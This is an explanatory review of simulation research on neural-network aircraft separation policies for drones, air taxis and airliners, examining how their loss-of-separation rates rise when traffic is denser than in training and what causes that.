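# Learned aircraft separation policies in traffic denser than their training, and limiting density before they act

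## What does a learned separation policy do, and what counts as dense traffic?

A tactical separation policy is a rule that gives aircraft in flight real-time instructions to keep them apart. These instructions are usually called advisories, such as "slow by 5 knots" or "hold the present speed". Air traffic controllers do this work for airliners today. Researchers have trained neural networks to do it, often for delivery drones and air taxis, and have found that the networks' performance depends on how crowded the airspace is. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, and much of it comes from two research groups, one at George Washington University with partners at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Airbus, and the other at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands.

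### Three layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides collision prevention into three layers. The first, strategic conflict management, happens largely before take-off. It covers route design, flight timing, and demand capacity balancing (DCB), which delays departures so that no merge or crossing point receives too many aircraft at once. The second layer, separation provision, keeps airborne aircraft a required distance apart and includes tactical separation policies. The third, collision avoidance, is used only if separation provision fails.

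The NASA report *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) gives times for the layers that keep drones apart. Tactical separation starts about three minutes before two drones would come dangerously close. Detect-and-avoid equipment takes over at one minute or less, for conflicts that tactical separation missed or failed to resolve, with an onboard collision avoidance system as backup. On crewed aircraft the last layer is TCAS, which follows fixed rules, or its successor ACAS X, which uses a probabilistic model of where the aircraft will be. Both resolve conflicts between two aircraft at a time by telling the pilots to climb or descend.

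In ICAO's concept, the strategic layer reduces the need for separation provision "to a designed level", so the scheme already includes limiting traffic to what the next layer can handle. The concept also excludes collision avoidance when calculating how safe separation provision, the middle layer, has to be, so that layer must be safe enough without it. Crowding affects the last layer too. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) sets out to correct an existing collision avoidance method because traditional systems fail in dense airspace.

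One reason to automate the middle layer is that most of the new aircraft are meant to fly without a pilot on board. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), also from NASA, adds that the economics of some missions push operators towards small teams of remote pilots supervising whole fleets. Another reason is the amount of traffic expected. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, expect drone traffic orders of magnitude denser than anything in crewed aviation, and Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, in *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect levels that human operators could not manage. According to *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, however, no regulation yet gives authorities a basis for letting an operator rely on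 automation to keep aircraft separated. The final US rule for drones flown beyond their operator's line of sight, known as Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Industry also disagrees about how much of the work should be done before take-off. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the drone delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differ over strategic and dynamic methods.

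### How close is too close

Chen, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, simulated air taxis under a learned policy, with and without departure delays. They use three distances:

- A loss of well clear (LoWC) occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 metres apart horizontally. It is a breach of caution, and on its own no emergency.
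- A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs within 150 metres. Crewed aviation normally adds a vertical condition, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, but the simulated air taxis all fly at the same altitude.
- A mid-air collision (MAC) occurs within 10 metres, roughly the width of an air taxi.

Collisions are too rare to count even in simulation, so Chen and colleagues estimate them by multiplying the number of NMACs by two factors. The first, 0.005038, is the chance that an NMAC is also a collision, which they obtained from 1,000 simulated flight hours with no intervention. The second, 0.005, is the share of NMACs that would remain if the aircraft carried ACAS X, a figure from an earlier study. Together the factors give about one collision for every 40,000 NMACs. Unlike the NMAC counts, the collision rates therefore assume the protection of ACAS X, a last layer that the simulation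 does not contain and that ICAO's concept would leave out. They also assume that both factors stay constant at any traffic density.

Other studies use different separation thresholds. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, count an intrusion when two drones are within 50 metres horizontally and in the same 50-foot layer of airspace. They define a conflict as an intrusion predicted to happen if both drones keep their present course. Several other authors use "conflict" for the intrusion itself.

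### How the network learns to give advisories

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The learner, or agent, takes in a state, which is a description of the situation at one moment, and selects an action. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a reward, a single number. A policy is a function from states to actions, and an episode is one run from a starting situation to an end point. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected total reward over an episode:

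π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy. For aircraft separation the rewards are mostly penalties: large ones for coming too close, small ones for time in the air and for each change of speed. The designers specify what they want to avoid, and the training process finds a way of avoiding it, at least in the traffic it runs on.

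That traffic is simulated, because training takes tens of thousands of episodes, some of which include crashes, and no one could run those with real aircraft. Both research groups use BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from TU Delft.

With many aircraft in the air, each one's best action depends on what the others do. If every aircraft learned separately, its neighbours' behaviour would keep changing as they learned, which makes training unstable. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, avoid this with a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) that trains one shared network on experience from all the aircraft. In use, each aircraft runs its own copy of the network and selects its own advisory based on its own surroundings. Several later studies, including Chen and colleagues', build on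 this design, called D2MAV-A.

In D2MAV-A, the ownship is the aircraft that needs an advisory, and the intruders are the other aircraft around it. The state includes the ownship's distance to its destination, its speed, acceleration and route, and the required separation. For each intruder, the state includes similar information, plus the distance between the two aircraft and the distance of each from the point where their routes cross.

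The difficulty is that the number of intruders changes all the time, while an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed size. Earlier designs took only the few nearest aircraft, or fed them in one by one in order of distance. But the nearest aircraft need not be the one that matters. An intruder close by may clear the crossing well before the ownship gets there, while one farther off is due at the same moment. D2MAV-A uses an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each intruder. If s is the processed ownship state and hᵢ the processed state of intruder i, the layer computes

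- a score for each intruder, sᵀW₁hᵢ, where W₁ is a table of numbers set in training;
- a weight, wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ), so that all the weights add up to 1;
- a weighted average of the intruders, c = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, and from it a summary, tanh(W₂c).

Three intruders with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The summary has the same length whether there are three intruders or thirty. The network joins this summary to the ownship's state and passes both through two more layers. These produce a probability for each of three actions (slower, hold, faster) and an estimate of future rewards, which is used only in training.

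The aircraft in the 2020 study are Airbus A320s that must stay 3 nautical miles apart and receive a new advisory every 12 seconds. Chen and colleagues adapted the design to air taxis. Every 4 seconds their network issues each aircraft an advisory to slow by 5 knots, hold its speed, or speed up by 5 knots, within limits of 10 and 70 knots. It responds only to aircraft within 1,500 metres, and in the final version only to those ahead. Aircraft cannot turn, climb or stop, which limits how they can avoid a conflict. Slowing from full speed to the minimum takes twelve advisories in a row, or about 45 seconds. Another version, in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023), also lets aircraft climb and descend between stacked lanes.

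Each episode in the 2024 study runs through a timetable of 30 flights on three routes, from the first departure to the last landing. The training program picks each episode's timetable at random from a set of 100. The spacing between flights in these timetables determines the training density, which is the range of crowding that the network learns from.

### Measuring density

Papers on learned separation policies do not share a unit for traffic density. Some fix the time between aircraft, including *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021). Others count the aircraft in a piece of airspace, including *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Mollinga and van Hoof, 2020), which studies airliners free to fly anywhere in a circular sector.

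| Study | Aircraft | Measure of density | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Air taxis | Flights through a bottleneck per 200 seconds; also average time between departures on a route | Limits of 1 to 11 flights; 30, 60 or 120 seconds |
| Brittain and colleagues (2020) | Airliners | Time between arrivals on a route | 3 to 6 minutes |
| Guo and colleagues | Aircraft on fixed routes | Time between aircraft | 2.6 to 3 minutes (high), 3 to 6 (default), 6 to 10 (low) |
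| Brittain and colleagues (2023) | Air taxis over New York | Fleet size | Up to about 200 flights at once |
| Mollinga and van Hoof | Airliners | Aircraft in a sector of 150 km radius | 11 or 16 on average |
| Groot and colleagues | Drones | Aircraft per square nautical mile | 25 to 300 in tests |

These figures can't be converted into one another without much more information. For example, calculating the load on a bottleneck (a merge or crossing point with limited throughput) from the time between departures requires knowing how many routes pass through it. In Chen and colleagues' busiest setting, an aircraft departs every 30 seconds on each route. In 200 seconds, about 13 aircraft would reach the first bottleneck, where two routes merge, and about 20 would reach the second, where a third route crosses.

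Counts per area also mislead because they ignore how much room each aircraft needs. Groot and colleagues' lightest traffic, 25 drones per square nautical mile, is about 47,000 times denser than Mollinga and van Hoof's average of 11 airliners in their sector. The factor drops to about four if one instead counts the aircraft inside a circle whose radius is the required separation, taking 50 metres for the drones and 3 nautical miles for the airliners. This measure still ignores altitude and how many of the aircraft are manoeuvring. In the TU Delft simulation, only about one drone in twenty manoeuvres, while the rest fly straight on as moving obstacles.

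The total number of aircraft in a test can be unrelated to traffic density. Brittain and colleagues ran their 2020 policy with 10 to 100 aircraft per episode and found steady performance, but the time between arrivals stayed the same, according to a footnote in the paper. A hundred aircraft took longer than ten to pass through the sector, and the airspace was about as full at any moment, so the result doesn't show that the policy copes with crowding. The ratio of test density to training density can be compared across studies to some extent, provided both densities use the same measure.

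An average traffic count can hide peaks well above the training density. Mollinga and van Hoof never allowed more than 10 aircraft in the sector during training. In their test with ordinary traffic, the average was 11 but the maximum was 25, two and a half times the training limit. With traffic raised by half, the average was 16 and the maximum 35. They found that conflicts occurred when the sector held more aircraft than normal. Groot and colleagues deliberately spread their drones evenly, and they warn that real traffic will have hotspots their results do not cover. A count per 200 seconds is also an average, so ten aircraft may arrive evenly spaced or mostly within a minute and give the same count.

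### Harder traffic and unfamiliar traffic

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. Training maximises the average reward over the states that occur in the training traffic, so nothing ensures a good advisory in states that rarely or never occur there. Heavier traffic brings such states: more intruders at once, smaller gaps, and more aircraft already close to their minimum speed. The attention layer accepts any number of intruders, so the network still produces an advisory and reports no error. Chen and colleagues name this as a key concern about the whole approach, since a policy used above its training density may give wrong advisories that lead to a conflict or an NMAC.

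Dense traffic is a harder problem in itself, so a rise in accidents with density does not prove distribution shift. Geometric methods, which calculate a safe course directly from positions and velocities, also get worse in dense traffic. Distribution shift cannot be the cause, because these methods are not trained. Groot and colleagues explain that as density rises, few or no conflict-free velocities are left. Ribeiro and colleagues blame the unpredictable behaviour that results when many neighbours manoeuvre at once.

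A policy may do worse in denser traffic because the task is harder or because its training did not prepare it. To measure the two effects separately, researchers can train one policy on light traffic and another on heavy traffic, test each in the traffic it was trained on, and then test the first in heavy traffic too. If the second policy does worse in heavy traffic than the first does in light traffic, that suggests the task is harder. If the first does worse than the second in heavy traffic, its training did not prepare it. Groot and colleagues ran both kinds of test, with training and testing at the same density in one experiment and at different densities in another. The comparison assumes that the policy trained on heavy traffic fairly represents what training can achieve there, but training may itself go badly when the simulated sky is too full.

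## How much worse do policies get in traffic denser than they were trained on?

At about 1.6 times its training density, a learned policy for airliners had 1.4 to 2.6 times as many aircraft losing separation, depending on route layout. Guo, Brittain and Wei measured this in 2021 in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*. The other main measurement, by Groot and colleagues, uses drones. It covers a much wider range of densities and, unlike the airliner study, includes policies trained on heavy traffic for comparison. Both studies predate 2025, but they remain the closest to a direct answer because most later studies trained policies on a range of densities and tested them within that range.

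### Airliners at closer spacing

Guo and colleagues trained the D2MAV-A network on a simple route layout, A, with aircraft entering each route 3 to 6 minutes apart. They then froze the network and tested it on three more complex layouts, B, C and D, not used in training. They tested each of these with light traffic (6 to 10 minutes apart), traffic at the training density, and heavy traffic (2.6 to 3 minutes apart).

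The score is the number of aircraft that leave the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another, averaged over 50 simulations. The maximum is evidently 30, since the best average in the study is 30.00 and Brittain and colleagues used 30 aircraft per run in 2020.

| Layout | Light traffic (6–10 min) | Training density (3–6 min) | Heavy traffic (2.6–3 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.40 | 24.60 | 22.60 |
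| C | 28.00 | 25.69 | 18.80 |
| D | 26.17 | 23.48 | 20.87 |

Only comparisons within a row isolate the effect of density, because the layouts also differ from the training layout. Subtracting each score from 30 gives the number of aircraft that lost separation. From training density to heavy traffic, this number rose from 5.4 to 7.4 on layout B, from 4.3 to 11.2 (more than a third of the aircraft) on C, and from 6.5 to 9.1 on D. Losses per hour rose faster, because heavy traffic also brings more aircraft through the sector each hour. They slightly more than doubled on B and D and roughly quadrupled on C. All of these losses are breaches of the 3-mile minimum, and the study does not report how many became near collisions.

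On layout B, the unfamiliar routes lowered the score more than the extra traffic did. Brittain and colleagues had used the same layout in 2020, and a policy both trained and tested there scored a perfect 30.0 over 200 episodes. The policy trained on A scored 24.60 on B at the same spacing, about 5.4 aircraft lower, though the comparison is approximate because the 2021 network has a small modification. Heavy traffic lowered the score by another 2.0. Choosing advisories at random scored 10.36 on B. On layout C, heavy traffic alone lowered the score by 6.9 aircraft. It is unclear why the drop was so much larger on C than on B or D.

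The heavy traffic was only just outside the training range, since training included gaps of 3 minutes and the shortest gap in the test was 2.6. But training hardly ever contained several short gaps in a row. If the simulator picks gaps evenly between 3 and 6 minutes, as in the 2020 study, five in a row below 3.5 minutes occur only about once in several thousand tries, while every gap in the heavy test was that short. Aircraft on the same route were still far apart, because 2.6 minutes is about 20 nautical miles at a typical airliner's cruising speed of 450 knots. The trouble was therefore probably at the crossings, where aircraft from several routes have to pass through each other's gaps.

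Chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Guo and colleagues give no spread for their averages, but individual runs of the random policy in 2020 varied by about 3 aircraft. An average over 50 runs would then be uncertain by about 0.4 aircraft, and the smallest drop is 2.0. However, the scores appear to come from a single trained network, and another training run might have produced a policy more or less sensitive to density.

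Scores rose on every layout when traffic was lighter than in training, so unfamiliar spacing is not harmful in itself. It did harm only in denser traffic, where the task is also harder. Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between training and use, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the added difficulty because it includes no policy trained at spacings of 2.6 to 3 minutes.

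### What a repair at run time recovered

The main purpose of the study was to test a repair that needs no further training. Guo and colleagues call it DODA, for dropout and data augmentation. Each time an aircraft needs an advisory, the software goes through four steps:

1. It makes five copies of the current state. To every number in each copy it adds a random error of up to a tenth of that number's full range.
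2. It runs the network five times on each copy, each time switching off about a fifth of the units in two hidden layers at random. This is dropout.
3. For each copy, it counts how often each advisory came up in the five passes and draws one at random in those proportions. Each copy thus supplies one vote.
4. It issues the advisory with the most votes.

The noisy copies represent errors in the measured positions and speeds. Dropout represents uncertainty about the network itself. If training covered a situation well, the network's output should change little when some of its units are removed.

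Voting makes the advisory that the network produces most often even more likely. Suppose each copy produces "slow down" on 60% of passes. The probability that "slow down" wins at least three of the five votes is then 0.68. If each copy produces it on 80% of passes, the probability is 0.94. An advisory that depends on one exact reading of the state tends to lose the vote. But if the network usually produces the wrong advisory, voting makes that advisory more likely.

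The next table gives the scores with the repair. The percentages are the share of the original losses of separation that it removed.

| Layout | Light traffic | Training density | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.83 (17%) | 27.60 (56%) | 26.40 (51%) |
| C | 30.00 (100%) | 29.81 (96%) | 29.20 (93%) |
| D | 26.80 (16%) | 25.05 (24%) | 24.40 (39%) |

With the repair, 29.2 of 30 aircraft got through on C, using the same trained network and the same speed changes. Nearly all the losses on C were therefore avoidable and came from bad advisories rather than from traffic too heavy to handle. On D, 5.6 aircraft per run still lost separation after the repair. Better advisories might have prevented this, or it may have been impossible to keep all the aircraft 3 miles apart by changing speed alone.

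The reason the repair works is less clear. Guo and colleagues tested its two halves, noisy copies and dropout, separately at the training density, and on every layout at least one half did better alone than both did together. Noisy copies alone scored 28.60 on layout B, against 27.60 for the combination, and dropout alone scored 26.20 on layout D, against 25.05. They found no pattern in which half did better, and for heavy traffic they report only the combination. The repair also takes 25 passes through the network per advisory, where the original took one. Disagreement among the passes might be useful as a warning that the traffic is unfamiliar, but Guo and colleagues use it only to choose the advisory.

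### Drones at up to twelve times the training density

Groot and colleagues simulated a disc of city airspace 3 kilometres in radius, divided into 16 layers, each reserved for drones heading in roughly the same direction. Most drones fly straight ahead at 10 metres per second. The policy controls only the few climbing or descending to another layer, setting their vertical speed, horizontal speed and heading. Its input covers the three drones that most urgently need avoiding. The reward is a penalty of −0.25 per time step for each drone that is too close, with nothing for saving time or distance. They mainly report the number of intrusions per climb or descent.

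The tests ranged from 25 drones per square nautical mile (about 206 in the disc at once) to 300 (about 2,473). As a baseline, Groot and colleagues trained a separate policy for each density and tested it at that density. They compared these policies with a geometric method called shortest way out, which predicts where two drones will come closest and, if that is too close, makes the smallest velocity change that would keep them apart.

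| Drones per square nautical mile | Intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres, geometric method | Intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres, policy trained at that density |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

Even policies trained at the density they were tested in had about five times as many intrusions at a density of 300 as at 25. The geometric method's rate rose about thirteenfold, slightly more than density did. Groot and colleagues conclude that learned policies cope better with crowding because training exposes them to complicated situations that a fixed formula handles badly. The table supports this only roughly, since the learned policy was 12% worse than the geometric method at 200. The comparison is also a little unfair to the geometric method, which assumes that both aircraft in a conflict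 will manoeuvre, when only one does here.

In the other experiment, Groot and colleagues trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested each at densities from 25 to 300. They report the results only in plots, which show the ranking clearly but not the exact size of the gaps. The policy trained at 25 had clearly more intrusions in dense traffic than the other two. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 were about equal up to a test density of 150. Above that, the policy trained at 2,000 had fewer intrusions than the one trained at 300, even at a test density of 300.

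Nobody expects drones to fly at a density of 2,000, and the authors describe such training scenarios as possibly unrealistic. The disc would hold about 16,500 drones. If they were spread evenly over the layers, a drone at a random spot would be within 50 metres of another about a quarter of the time, compared with 4% at 300 and 0.4% at 25. Still, the policy trained at 2,000 performed best when tested at 300. Some of the baseline's 24.5 intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres at 300 therefore came from training that could have been better, so the baseline in the table overstates how hard dense traffic has to be.

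### A habit that works only in light traffic

The policy trained at 25 had learned to fly differently from the densely trained policies. Its climbs and descents took longer as test density rose, while theirs did not. Groot and colleagues interpret this as loitering. A drone can safely wait in a nearly empty layer until the way ahead is clear, but it has no safe place to wait when the layers are full.

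A rough calculation shows how waiting becomes more dangerous as density rises. Suppose a drone waits in one layer while the others pass at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. Another drone would come within 50 metres about every 37 minutes at 25 drones per square nautical mile, and about every 3 minutes at 300. Waiting half a minute therefore adds almost no risk at 25 but a real risk at 300, and training at 25 would not have penalised the habit enough to remove it.

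All three policies slowed down as traffic got denser, but the one trained at 25 also flew faster horizontally than the others at every density. Groot and colleagues tentatively call the slower policies, those trained in denser traffic, more cautious. These policies also had fewer conflicts, meaning predicted intrusions, although the reward contains no penalty for conflicts. This is probably because dodging one drone in dense traffic often puts the aircraft in the way of another, so a policy that avoids conflicts altogether gets fewer penalties. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues found similar preventive behaviour at a single density in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, where drones that could change speed or heading often did so when no conflict was predicted.

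### Dense training in light traffic

Training on dense traffic has a drawback in sparse traffic. At test densities of 25 and 50, the policy trained at 2,000 lost its advantage over the geometric method and had about the same intrusion rate. Its intrusions also became more severe, meaning that the drones came closer together when they intruded. Groot and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on dense traffic may be unfit for use below some density, and they call for more research into the cause.

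This reversal is fairly mild. The geometric method had 2.64 intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres at 25, and the learned policy trained at 25 had 4.97, so a policy that equals the geometric method there still has about half the intrusions of one trained for that traffic. As with the airliners, using a policy in lighter traffic than it was trained on did much less harm than using it in heavier traffic.

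It also means that the policy trained at 25 was not very good to begin with. Intrusions are so rare in light traffic that a policy gets few examples to learn from. Groot and colleagues show learning curves for the policies trained at 100, 200 and 300, which level off after about 20,000 manoeuvres, but not for the policy trained at 25. That policy may therefore fail in dense traffic partly because it had too little practice with conflicts of any kind, and only partly because the conflicts it practised on were unlike those in dense traffic.

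The authors name another limit besides the even spread of the traffic. Although many aircraft are in the air, most of them never react, so the problem is close to a single-agent one. The authors leave open whether the findings hold when every aircraft is manoeuvring at once.

### When every aircraft follows the policy

Ribeiro and colleagues partly answered that in an earlier Delft study. They put all the drones under one learned policy, with each drone responding to its four nearest neighbours. They trained the policy at 4 drones per square nautical mile and tested it at 2, 4 and 6. All the drones started at the same altitude. Groot and colleagues' densities were higher, at 25 to 300, but 25 drones per square nautical mile spread over 16 layers is only about 1.6 per layer.

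When it controlled only heading and speed, the policy allowed fewer losses of separation at half the training density than a geometric method of the same family as shortest way out. At the training density, the two performed about equally. At one and a half times the training density, the policy's performance deteriorated. Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted this, and they suggest that a policy may have to be trained at a density at least as high as the one in which it will be used.

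They did not train a policy at a density of 6, but the geometric method, which needs no training, offers a partial substitute. In Groot and colleagues' first experiment, where training density rose along with test density, the learned policies tended to improve relative to the geometric method as traffic got denser, whereas in this one, where training density stayed fixed, the learned policy's advantage shrank. A training mismatch would produce this pattern, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

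When the policy could also use climbs and descents, it produced far fewer predicted conflicts than the geometric method in the densest traffic. But it did not generalise well on actual losses of separation, which are what matter for safety, so the number of conflicts would have been misleading.

### Measurements since 2025

In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a policy with three fixed-wing aircraft at a time and tested it with three, five and ten. The aircraft fly through air corridors 600 metres wide and should stay at least 300 metres apart. The table gives the share of their time in the corridors that they spent closer than that, over 100 episodes per setting.

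| Corridors | 3 aircraft (as in training) | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Two in succession | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| One that splits into two | 2% | 7% | 12% |

No aircraft collided, but the breaches became deeper. With ten aircraft in a single corridor, they averaged 97 metres, about a third of the required distance. Aloor and Balakrishnan treat such breaches as moments when a separate tactical system would have to step in. On that reading, the backup would be needed almost none of the time with three aircraft and as much as a sixth of the time with ten.

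Some of this increase would probably occur under any policy, because space is tight. Ten aircraft in single file at 300-metre spacing stretch over 2.7 kilometres, and the single corridor is 1.6 kilometres long, although they need not all be inside at once and have some room to fly side by side. The traffic also differs from what the policy was trained on. Part of each aircraft's input describes its two nearest neighbours, which were always the only other traffic in training with three aircraft. Without a policy trained on ten aircraft, the results cannot show how much of the increase comes from the tight space and how much from the difference between training and testing.

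Other recent work varies traffic without testing beyond the training density. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) varies the number of air taxis per route around a nominal demand and tests on timetables left out of training. With 10 to 15 training timetables, the gap in results between familiar and unfamiliar timetables became negligible, so unfamiliar traffic of about the usual density need not be a problem. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises the density step by step during training. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) trains on 1 to 20 aircraft and tests within that range. Chen and colleagues run their air taxi policy in lighter and heavier traffic, but they vary the traffic by capping the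 flow through bottlenecks, so their results reflect the cap as much as the policy.

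## Why do the advisories go wrong as density rises?

Advisories go wrong partly because the policies lack training in dense traffic. Groot and colleagues gave their three drone policies the same input, manoeuvres and reward, so differences in training traffic are the most likely reason the policy trained at 25 drones per square nautical mile had the most intrusions in dense traffic. Other causes would affect even a well-trained policy. Aircraft can run out of room to manoeuvre, and only so many can pass a merge point in a given time. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly, and for others they offer untested explanations that fit the results.

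### More encounters, with more aircraft in each

N aircraft form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come too close. The number of others that any one aircraft might meet roughly doubles. Li and colleagues simulated aircraft flying between random points, without avoiding each other, in a square of airspace 10 kilometres wide. When the take-off rate rose sixfold, from 10 to 60 flights per square kilometre per hour, near mid-air collisions per flight hour rose almost in proportion, by a factor of 5.2.

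Encounters with several intruders become common faster than that. Suppose aircraft are scattered at random and each has, on average, 0.1 others close enough to matter. About 5% of encounters then involve two or more intruders. At twelve times the density, the span of Groot and colleagues' tests, the average is 1.2 and the share is 48%. The training data from the lighter traffic would therefore contain few examples of a situation that makes up about half of encounters in the heavier traffic.

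Li and colleagues also measured this shift. At 5 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, more than half of the encounters involved a single intruder, and the share involving several intruders rose as traffic grew. They found that avoidance systems were less effective against more than one intruder. The increase in multi-aircraft encounters is thus well established, but it is less certain how much of a learned policy's failure comes from having too few of them in its training.

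The best evidence on this is indirect. Groot and colleagues found that their policy trained at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile began to outperform the one trained at 300 at a test density of 150. They argue that the two policies should have stayed level if they were equally good at handling one intruder and at handling several. They conclude that training needs a variety of conflicts as well as a large number. Their argument rests on total intrusions, which they did not break down by the number of aircraft involved.

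An earlier study from the same Delft group reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of policy. In *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020) used a network only to choose how far ahead a geometric method should look for conflicts and whether it should change speed, heading or altitude. They trained the network with about 211 drones in the air and tested it with 172, 211 and 259. It allowed fewer losses of separation than the best fixed settings they knew of with 172 and 211 drones, but more with 259, only 23% above the training level. They attribute this to states with many intruders, which had been uncommon in training.

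### Aircraft missing from the input

A network can't respond to an aircraft that isn't in its input. Many designs include only a few neighbours, because each additional one multiplies the number of possible situations and lengthens training. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2023), in *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that selecting aircraft this way introduces human biases, since the designer decides in advance which ones matter.

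In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, each drone responds only to its four nearest neighbours. They suggest that one reason their policy got worse above its training density is that the drone is "blind" to some intruders when there are more of them. They did not test this by adding more neighbours to the input.

Li and colleagues compared systems that consider different numbers of intruders, although their basic systems use tables of precomputed values instead of trained networks. In a stress test, two to seven aircraft started in a ring, all heading for the centre. With more than two aircraft, the system that avoided only the closest intruder had by far the highest chance of a near collision. Ignoring the others is clearly dangerous in that setting, but a limit of one aircraft is much tighter than a limit of four.

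Two other results suggest that a limited input is not the main problem. The first comes from Groot and colleagues' policies, which have room in their input for three drones within 556 metres in the layers still to be crossed. At 25 drones per square nautical mile, each layer holds on average 0.4 drones within that distance, so three places are often enough. At 300 there are about 5 per layer, and at 2,000 about 35. The policy trained at 2,000 therefore learned with most of the surrounding traffic missing from its input, yet it had the fewest intrusions at 300. Missing aircraft may have harmed all three policies in dense traffic, but they can't explain why the one trained at 25 did worst.

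The second result is from the 2020 study, in which the policy's input was the number of intruders in each of four directions (ahead, behind, left and right). The counts left out distance but included every intruder, and the policy still lost its advantage above the training density.

The attention layer in Chen and colleagues' network has no such cut-off, but combining all intruders into one summary may itself cause problems in dense traffic. An urgent intruder with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.79 when there are two harmless intruders with scores of 0. Its weight drops to 0.42 with ten harmless intruders and 0.20 with 29, even though the danger is the same. A network trained in dense traffic could learn to score the urgent aircraft higher, and a score of 5 would raise its weight among 29 harmless intruders to 0.84. Training in light traffic would do little to teach it this.

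The summary is also an average, so it contains little information about how many aircraft there are. If every intruder had an exact double, each weight would halve and the average would stay the same. Real aircraft never match exactly, but a stream of ten similar aircraft could produce much the same summary as a stream of five. Both problems follow from the formula, but it is only plausible that they cause bad advisories in practice. Chen and colleagues describe the layer without testing how its output changes as the number of intruders grows.

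### One avoided conflict creates another

An aircraft that turns or slows to avoid another may move into the path of a third. Researchers call the resulting chain the domino effect, and they measure it by running the same traffic with and without conflict resolution:

domino effect parameter = (conflicts with resolution − conflicts without) / conflicts without

If the traffic produces 1,000 predicted breaches of separation when no aircraft manoeuvres and 1,300 when resolution is switched on, the parameter is 0.3.

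Li and colleagues show how large the effect can be. One of their systems accounts for every intruder within 1,000 metres. It rates each possible turn against each intruder separately, then chooses the turn whose worst rating is best. The table compares this system with one that avoids only the closest intruder and with no avoidance. Neither avoidance system uses a neural network.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Near collisions per 1,000 flight hours: no avoidance | Closest intruder only | All intruders | Route length with all intruders (direct route = 1) |
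|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 29.0 | 92.3 | 7.7 |

Up to 40 take-offs, the more cautious system is the safer of the two. At 60, it has slightly more near collisions per flight hour than there are with no avoidance. Li and colleagues explain that the system reacts too readily, which makes routes wind about and causes aircraft to encounter more intruders. If speeds stay the same, a route 7.7 times as long also means roughly 7.7 times as many aircraft in the air at once, at the same take-off rate. The avoidance system thus raises the density it must handle. Near collisions per flight are about eight times as frequent as with no avoidance. The loitering by Groot and colleagues' sparsely trained policy would add to density in the same way, though far less.

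The evidence is more mixed for learned policies. When Ribeiro and colleagues' four-neighbour policy could control only heading and speed, it made larger changes of course than the geometric method. During training this led to more secondary conflicts and, they believe, more losses of separation. Above its training density, the policy was worse than the geometric method at preventing losses but had slightly fewer conflicts, so the domino effect can't easily explain why it did worse.

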